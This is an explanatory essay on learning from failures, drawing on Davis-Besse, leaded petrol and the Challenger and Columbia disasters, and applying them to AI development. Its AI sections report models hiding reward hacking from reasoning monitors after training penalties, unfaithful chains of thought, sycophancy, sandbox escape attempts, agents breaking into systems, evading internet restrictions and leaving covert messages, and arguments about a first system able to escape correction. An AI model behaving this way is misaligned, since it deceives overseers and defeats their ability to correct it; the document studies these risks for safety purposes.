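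A disaster proves that a particular kind of failure can happen, even one that nobody had listed, and companies find disasters hard to ignore. The nuclear industry set up INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, whereas the earlier warning from Davis-Besse had sat in a company's files for longer than that. But disasters are too rare to show how common each cause is, and people may prepare for a repeat of the last one and miss a different one.

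Minor events do less harm and happen more often, but learning from them requires working out what would have happened in worse conditions. Dunn did this when he asked what would have happened at Davis-Besse if the reactor had been at full power. Someone who looked only at the undamaged fuel might have misread the same event as proof that the safeguards worked.

This reasoning works when the minor and major events share a cause and differ in some condition that engineers can identify, such as a reactor's power or a car's speed. Even then, the ratio of minor to major events may change. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash for every 68 crashes with a nonfatal injury. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 14 nonfatal injury crashes would predict 0.2 fatal ones. That prediction could be very inaccurate, because many deaths in human drivers' crashes involve alcohol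 or speeding, and a driverless car's worst crashes may have other causes.

Minor accidents are not a reliable guide to major ones when the major hazard has no smaller version that anyone has experienced, or when a response that works in a small accident does harm in a large one. Fukushima's owners could not have learned about a 14-metre tsunami from pump failures. Nor could Cruise have used minor collisions to find out what its cars would do with a person underneath.

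AI developers face both situations. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox to finish a harmless task is a warning like Davis-Besse, because engineers can ask what the same behaviour would lead to with wider access or a more dangerous task. Millions of polite conversations are more like Fukushima's years of smooth operation. They are good evidence about ordinary use, but almost no evidence about what the model would do in a situation no user has yet put it in.

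## When faults stay hidden or cannot be undone

Every successful repair described so far began with somebody noticing a fault while there was still time to act. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth asks what happens when nobody does. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth reasons that if this process works for AI too, humanity will probably be fine. He thinks a catastrophe would most likely happen because the process had broken down, so he wants safety researchers to concentrate on the ways it could. His argument does not include an estimate of how likely a breakdown is.

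Two possible causes of hidden or irreversible faults were already well known. An AI system's abilities might increase so suddenly that developers have to get the first system after the jump right, or a system might behave well only to avoid correction. Wentworth thought some more ordinary causes were at least as important. Developers may unintentionally train a system to hide a fault, they may not know what to look for, or the harm may take too long to appear.

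### Training a fault out of sight

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Hiding errors is easier than fixing them, so the programmers stop their programs from reporting them. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers still get broken software, and the executive has lost the information needed to repair it.

He argues that developers make the same mistake with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. This removes some of the faults that raters notice, but it also favours any fault they tend to overlook, even if the model isn't trying to deceive them.

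The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits only part of his account. Users in OpenAI's trial missed the model's flattery, but people complained about it within days of the full release, so a fault that one group misses may be obvious to another.

Even without training on a test, a developer can hide a fault from itself by changing the model until it passes the test. Suppose that one in ten attempted repairs removes the fault, one in ten only hides it from the test, and the other eight do nothing. The developer discards the repairs that do nothing, so the version that passes has an even chance of still containing the fault. Making more attempts does not improve those odds, but a second test would if it detects the fault in a different way and the developer has not used it to choose the repair.

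#### Google's accidental penalty

Google has measured how training can hide a fault. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

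| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning | fell 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | rose 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The ones the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the ones it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged progress by counting hacking-related terms would still have seen a large improvement.

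When Google removed the reasoning from view in a comparable run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. OpenAI had found the effect earlier in different models. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent.

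In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) explains why training might have this effect. He analyses agents that gain reward for finishing a task and lose reward if an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent gets 1 point for finishing and loses 5 if caught. It finishes 20 per cent of the time when it obeys the rule and 90 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Breaking the rule then earns an extra 0.7 points on average before penalties, so it increases the agent's average reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than 14 per cent of violations.

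The developer could raise the penalty to 50 points, and breaking the rule would then benefit the agent only if the monitor caught fewer than 1.4 per cent of violations. But a heavier penalty also gives the agent more to gain from evading the monitor. Baum warns that further training can then make an agent less safe by making it better at evasion, and he proposes that a safe method should make an agent safer the more it is trained. His analysis is theoretical, but in Google's run training measurably made misbehaviour harder to see.

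The earlier estimates of how many times a fault occurs before someone reports it assumed a fixed detection probability, *d*. If training lowers *d* from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the fault will occur an average of 1,000 times, rather than ten, before the first report. The developer will receive fewer reports and may think the repair has worked.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors and uses what they find to fix weaknesses elsewhere, such as flawed training tasks. Mowshowitz also reports that Argon can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. This drop in performance offers some protection for as long as models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

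#### Hiding without a penalty

A model's reasoning can mislead even if nobody has penalised it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations labelled unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures.

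Ordinary training settings can also affect how visible a fault is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic experiment using openly available models. When the researchers added a standard penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, the model still learned to cheat, but in its written reasoning it appeared to be solving the problem honestly.

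Such reasoning can make a monitor miss violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of an earlier model's work for violations. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the model's actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, and other researchers have found cases in which reading the reasoning helps. Still, a developer cannot assume that giving a monitor more to read will raise *d*.

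### Not knowing what to look for

In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works, and its owner publishes it. The owner never thought to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and using it to generate electricity, however long, would not have shown that they could. By the time anyone finds out, the plans have spread too widely to withdraw, like the weights of a published model.

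Something similar, though much milder, has happened with a real model. The CoTControl test measures how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, an ability that would help it mislead a monitor. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this test than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. People had been using the model, but ordinary use gave them no reason to check for this ability.

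Open-ended searches help somewhat. OpenAI's automated audit found calculator hacking, the trick of using a web browser for arithmetic, though nobody had listed it beforehand. But somebody still has to recognise that what the audit finds is a problem. Wentworth compares this to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. An adviser might warn that the powder will explode, but the lord knows too little chemistry to tell good advice from bad. To test the powder himself, he would have to mix something that may explode, following instructions he doesn't understand.

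#### Leaded petrol

Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of harm that appears late. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. It went on sale in petrol in 1923 and worked as promised. But car exhaust spread lead through the air and soil, and lead harms children's brains at doses too low to make them obviously ill. Wentworth argues that only a huge test lasting decades could have revealed this, and selling the fuel to the public served as that test.

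The history suggests that people had a better chance to learn than he allows. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and public-health scientists also warned about the exhaust. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which studied 252 men and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The committee also warned that wider use and longer experience might reveal slower kinds of poisoning, and asked for the research to continue. But it left that research largely to the companies with a stake in the fuel, which paid for most of it over the next four decades.

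The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, though other sources of lead were also declining. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to exhaust from leaded petrol had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of 824 million points, an average of about 2.6 points per person.

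Delay changes the sum for how often a fault occurs before its repair. Without delay, the average was 1/*d* + *rT*, where *r* is the number of occurrences a day and *T* is the number of days the repair takes. If the harm becomes visible only *L* days after the use that caused it, the average becomes

1/*d* + *r*(*L* + *T*)

In the earlier example, a fault that occurred 100 times a day had occurred 1,300 times before it was repaired. If the harm takes two years to appear, the fault will affect another 73,000 people before it is repaired. Better reporting would not reduce that number. The developer can reduce it by limiting how many people use the system, or by finding an early sign of the harm, as doctors did when they learned to measure lead in blood.

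### The first system that can escape correction

A developer might notice a fault at once and still be unable to repair it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs as follows:

1. At some level of ability, an AI system could defeat any attempt to correct it or switch it off.
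2. Developers can try out their methods and survive a failure only on systems below that level.
3. If the first system above that level is misaligned, nobody will get the chance to repair it.
4. The methods therefore have to work the first time on a more capable kind of system than any on which developers have tried them.

Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "first critical try". He and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it is in flight.

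Success on the first try would not be enough either. If each system above the threshold had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one such failure among 50 systems would be about 39 per cent. The risk might fall if the early systems helped to control the later ones.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must get the first critical try right, but argued that researchers can learn a great deal beforehand from experiments on weaker systems, including ones that fail. The danger is that nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before going ahead.

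Yudkowsky counters that those lessons may not carry over. Some faults may appear only when a system understands its situation well enough to plan around its overseers, or has options that weaker systems lacked. Several safeguards could then fail at the same time, because they all relied on the system being weak.

Evidence from today's models partly supports each side. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning makes the model hide its intent. Google found the same in a different model family, and by October 2026 it was acting on the finding with a much more capable model. The lesson carried over between models, so Christiano could reasonably claim it as the kind of learning he had in mind.

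Other findings have been less consistent. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. But when Anthropic trained a version of Claude to cheat, the cheating mostly stayed within graded tasks. The attempt to reproduce Anthropic's earlier experiment on open models found severe misalignment, but not consistently across tests. If researchers cannot yet predict how bad behavior spreads in models they can fully inspect and retrain, they have little basis for predicting it in a far more capable system.

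#### An argument about careful iteration

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms considers the question from a more favourable starting point, an imagined AI system of roughly human ability that is mostly *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. A cautious team runs thousands of copies, reads their reasoning, studies their internal workings and sets traps for misbehaviour. Harms asks whether the team could improve the system step by step until it was fully corrigible.

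Harms thinks it probably could not, but rejects Wentworth's view that the attempt is certain to fail. He puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms offers this calculation as thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the three disasters are independent. On his figures, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent if the same conditions tend to produce all three, or zero if they tend to occur in different circumstances.

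Wentworth replied that training can select for a model that writes as though it had searched its own mind for bad intentions, but not for one that actually does the search, and that pretending may even be easier. Harms compared this to testing a pupil on algebra. The pupil might be cheating or repeating memorised tricks, but passing harder and more varied tests is still evidence of understanding. Wentworth answered that people who measure a convenient substitute for what they care about are usually measuring something else, and may draw exactly the wrong conclusion.

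The studies of evaluation awareness give Wentworth some support, since a model's guess about a test's purpose can raise or lower its score. But OpenAI compared one of its tests with real use, which showed how inaccurate the test was and that it still ranked models fairly well. A substitute measure can be useful if developers can check it against real use, but for the first system able to escape correction, that check would come too late.

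### Whether progress is continuous

How much developers can learn from weaker systems depends partly on how closely the last system they can correct resembles the first one they cannot. In 2025, OpenAI argued for learning from each system how to make the next one safe, but this argument relied on progress being continuous.

Some broad measures do support that assumption. METR reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention in July 2026, Mowshowitz judged it modestly better than expected but in line with the trend (*AI #178*, 2026).

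Some abilities have appeared much more abruptly. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and nearly all scored below 5 per cent. That July, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when a certain kind of algebraic transformation can be reversed. Mowshowitz wrote that AI systems were "suddenly solving a bunch of long standing open math problems".

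A model can improve steadily and still gain new abilities suddenly. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish the task in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it will finish 90 per cent of the time. A developer that tracks mistakes per step will see steady progress, but if it tracks only finished tasks, the ability will seem to appear suddenly. The same could happen with breaking out of a secure network, which also takes many steps.

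Rapid development can make lessons go out of date even without a leap. Google published a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Two weeks later it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Mowshowitz wrote looked like a large leap over Argon (*AI #192*, 2026). He said the new model largely invalidated his examination of Argon's safety documents, though the documents could serve as a basis for examining Carbon. Announcement dates exaggerate the pace, since Google must have been working on both models for some time. But people outside Google had only two weeks to learn from Argon's use before Google announced Carbon.

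Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies even if abilities grow smoothly, because some system will still be the first that can escape correction. Smooth growth helps if systems try to escape before they are good at it, because developers can then learn from a series of failed attempts. Current models do try to escape. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 attempted to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

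A system that understood its position well enough to wait for a good chance would give no such warnings. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Mowshowitz wrote that AI systems were not yet trying very hard to hide their actions or intent, and that he expected this to change. If escape attempts became rarer, developers would need other evidence to tell whether their models had become safer or were waiting for a better chance.

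### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's answer

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* (The Atlantic, 3 October 2026). He described iterative deployment as OpenAI's name for trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central objection, that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He also warned that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable.

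The first claim is close to true by definition, since a developer that learns from failures in use must have some. OpenAI accepts this in its case for the practice and relies on the failures being small. The dispute is therefore about the second claim. Suppose that with each generation of models OpenAI halves the number of serious failures, while the damage from each one triples. Its engineers could truthfully report fewer serious failures each time, but the expected damage would grow by 50% per generation and be more than seven times as high after five.

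Robinson relies mainly on a few incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in and a later case in which a model got past its internet restrictions. These went further than the misuse of GPT-3 or the flattery of GPT-4o in one respect, because OpenAI's own agents were attacking or evading computer systems. But they don't establish a rate of growth. Companies have also begun to disclose more, and the flattery may have harmed more people than the break-in did.

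The Express Tribune's headline, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), made his conclusion sound more absolute than it was. Asianet Newsable quotes the condition it left out: "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over." By that outlet's account, he meant a situation in which companies can no longer rely on learning from their mistakes afterwards.

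Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that AI companies should draw more on safety expertise from other fields. He also said that before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking." He wanted AI labs to resemble nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error cannot cause a catastrophe.

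Aviation and nuclear power are awkward models for ending trial and error, because aviation became safe largely by investigating crashes and the nuclear industry reformed itself after Three Mile Island. Layers of protection can also fail together, as they did at Fukushima. But both industries do more than AI developers to keep one mistake from becoming a disaster, and Robinson's advice to do the same is sound even if his other arguments are wrong.

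OpenAI told reporters that it does not let its models outgrow its ability to "safely manage and secure" them, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that the company had recently cancelled its latest model after finding safety problems in tests, and had stopped training its most advanced models.

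So OpenAI does sometimes slow down. Cancelling a model because of test results answers Robinson better than pausing after a break-in, because the company acted before the model reached the public. But a company can only decide to hold back a model if somebody sees the problem. OpenAI does not explain in its statement how it would recognise a model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere. Robinson's new science would have to provide a way to do that.

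### Calculation in place of trial

In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb faced a risk they could not test by trial. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to make nitrogen in the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. The United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed a fuller analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946.

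They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen could release with the energy that hot air would radiate away, without trying to predict exactly what the air would do. This was enough because a fire can spread only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Even with generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The narrowest margin was a factor of 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb then under consideration could make the air. They found a further process that would carry energy away and widen the margin. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

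Eight years later, American weapons designers badly underestimated the power of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They expected it to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15. Radioactive fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September.

The designers misjudged how the fuel would react. About 40 per cent of its lithium was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, producing more tritium and freeing neutrons to drive further reactions. Because the designers had left out this reaction, even perfect arithmetic would have given them the wrong answer.

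Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only to show that one quantity stayed below another, so they could assume the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure. The designers of Castle Bravo instead wanted the most accurate single figure for the yield. If they had estimated the largest possible explosion by counting all the lithium as fuel, their figure for the fuel would have been two and a half times as large. Scaling their predicted yield in proportion gives 15 megatons, which was the actual yield. The exact match is partly luck, because a bomb's energy does not grow in proportion to its fuel, but a deliberately pessimistic estimate would have warned them.

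The Castle Bravo test did serious harm and only partly corrected the designers' theory. Five weeks later, they tested a bomb called Koon, which they expected to release about 1 megaton, but it released about a tenth of that. They had learned about lithium-7 from Castle Bravo, but Koon failed for a different reason.

A calculation can also be no more trustworthy than the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set this out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The chance of a disaster is

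P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the safety argument. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Past a certain point, refining the calculation achieves little, and independent checks on the argument achieve much more.

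An AI developer can sometimes use the same reasoning as in the atmosphere case. It can assume the worst, that a model will try every possible escape route, and then show that none of them works. This argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. But the developer may overlook a route, which is the kind of mistake made at Bikini. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents were meant to work alone but found a shared system through which they could leave one another messages.

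For other dangers, nobody can yet calculate the risk. When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they could rely on well-tested laws for how hot gas loses energy, and physicists could safely measure nitrogen reactions in a laboratory. AI researchers have no comparable law that limits how persuasive a model can become, or how differently it may behave once people can no longer correct it. They can run safe experiments on parts of the problem, as Anthropic did when it deliberately trained a model to cheat, but they do not yet know how to use those results to set an upper limit on what a much more capable system would do.

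## How repeated success can make risk seem normal

When people cannot calculate how dangerous a new system is, they judge it largely by how earlier systems turned out. A long run without a disaster is reassuring, sometimes rightly, but it can also lead an organisation to accept former warning signs as routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

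### How damaged seals became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. At every joint between segments, two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside, with the secondary ring backing up the primary one. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. On Challenger's last flight, a joint in the right booster failed.

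In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a cycle that NASA had gone through many times before then:

1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledge it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

When the shuttle came back safely, the damage that NASA had just accepted became the baseline for the next review. Engineers then asked whether new damage was worse than the last damage, although under the original design any damage at all meant that something was wrong. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) gives the record:

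| Flight | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had worn 0.053 inches off a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the headquarters review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had worn the primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test, so NASA accepted the risk |
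| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, gas had passed primary rings and heat had reached a secondary one | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The 1984 decision relied on a margin of about 5 per cent between the worst damage Thiokol thought possible and the damage a ring had survived in a test. A year later, a ring suffered nearly twice the supposed maximum damage. NASA and Thiokol concluded that the leak check before launch had missed a faulty ring, and they raised the air pressure used in the check.

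They already knew that the high-pressure air used in this remedy could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting jets of hot gas through. Engineers had found damage to the seals between booster segments on only one of the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure for those joints in 1984, they found it on more than half of the flights.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why conscientious engineers did not see a trend in the booster damage. Some signals were mixed, because one or more flights without damage followed a flight with it, which seemed to show that a repair had worked. Others were weak, because they came from conditions that nobody expected to recur, such as the record cold of January 1985. Eventually the damage appeared so often that it seemed to be part of how the boosters worked. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* quotes her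 summary that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

### Reckless managers or a faulty system

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is no reason to feel safer about the next. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how Vaughan first suspected misconduct, then changed her mind at the National Archives, where she found records of NASA's staff consistently following the agency's own procedures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) agreed with her. It objected to Feynman's comparison because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff judged each launch safe at the time.

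The two accounts call for different remedies. If managers gambled knowingly, NASA could fix the problem by replacing them. It did move or retire the managers responsible, and changed its procedures. But seventeen years after Challenger, it lost Columbia and another crew of seven after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck the wing.

The foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. Pieces had come off one part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which NASA had pictures. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. Managers gave this event a lower classification than similar earlier ones, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. By then NASA had a formal term, "in-family", for a problem that resembled earlier ones. Engineers gave such problems less attention, so they could treat a fault as less urgent because it had happened before.

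The Columbia accident is good evidence that replacing individuals was not enough. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Vaughan's theory than it looks. She worked on the accident investigation board's staff as a researcher and writer, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

Officially, the damage had become normal, but several of the people at Thiokol who worked most closely on the rings never saw it that way. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". That October Robert Ebeling, a manager there, began a report with the word "HELP!" The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against it because of the cold, but the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

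Vaughan attributes the gap to what she calls *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's layers obscure how serious a problem is without anybody hiding it. NASA held a series of reviews before each flight, but the senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their information. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings had shrunk to a single chart, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top review. NASA's internal safety staff were supposed to check the agency, but they depended on it for money and authority.

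The record-keeping failed as well. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a repair. When the commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had proposed closing it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, NASA's system listed the problem as closed. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, later called that entry an error.

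### Trimming the margin after each success

NASA's standards also slipped where nothing had visibly gone wrong. In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) call the general process *fine-tuning*. Engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals while trying to learn from experience. Each success makes them more confident of the next, so they keep adjusting the system in ways that lower the chance of success, until something serious fails.

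Suppose, as an invented example, that a launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and that after every success the organisation saves money in a way that raises the risk by a fifth. No single change looks alarming. The organisation has about a two in three chance of completing 24 launches safely, but by the 25th the risk has reached 8 per cent, even though its safety record looks better than ever.

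Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes how NASA relaxed a safety limit for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule let an engine fly for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. Cracks later appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, removing the factor of two. Some officials defended the new limit by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure. No engine had ever failed by that definition, but the Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack as a failure.

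Feynman made a similar objection about the O-rings. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth that would make it fail. But engineers build in a safety factor to cope with loads they did not expect. The design of a new bridge has already failed if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its planned load.

### What 24 safe flights proved

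Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. If the chance of a loss was *p* on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.12. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the record was therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a loss on almost one flight in eight.

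Feynman reported that the working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The record barely helped to choose between them:

- If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent.
- If management was right, the chance was 0.99999²⁴, or about 99.98 per cent.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.27, so the run of safe flights was only 1.27 times as likely under management's estimate as under the other. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first launch should have raised their confidence in management's from 50 to 56 per cent. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights for the ratio to reach 20.

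A failure is much more informative than a success. After Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, the whole record favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of nearly 800. The shuttle flew 135 times in all, with two losses, or about one in 68 flights.

Better evidence was available before the accident. A range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might reduce the rate for solid rockets to just under 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that crewed flights were different, and that engineering judgement should replace numerical probabilities. Will Willoughby, formerly the agency's head of reliability, said that "statistics don't count for anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

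### The pattern in the cold

Even the shuttle's own record contained more information than the number of safe returns. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather made damage to the rings more likely. They looked at the temperatures for the flights with ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F (12°C to 24°C) with no obvious pattern.

They should also have looked at the flights without damage. The Presidential Commission found that heat or gas had affected the seals between booster segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA never recovered the boosters from one of those 20, which leaves 19 warmer flights to compare. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

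Thiokol also had laboratory results from June 1985. Its engineers had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to test whether the rubber would spring back quickly enough to keep a seal. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The joint on Challenger was at about 31°F.

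The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) later worked out what NASA could have learned from the flight data. They used the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters to estimate how the chance of damage changed with temperature, then combined this with an assessment of how damage could lead to a disaster. By their estimate, the risk of a catastrophic failure of these joints was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and about 2 per cent at 60°F, so waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the danger. Cherry's *Challenger*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo, uses the case to show students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

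The 13 per cent estimate is rough because it extends a trend from 23 flights to a temperature 22 degrees below the coldest of them, which was at 53°F. The three statisticians also knew which variable to examine, but Thiokol's engineers had suspected temperature before the launch, and anybody could have added the undamaged flights to the comparison that evening.

### How people react to near misses

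The managers' reasoning may reflect a more general habit. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that when only luck prevents a failure, people count the event as a success and feel safer afterwards. To test this, they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed, although luck was the only difference between the near miss and the failure.

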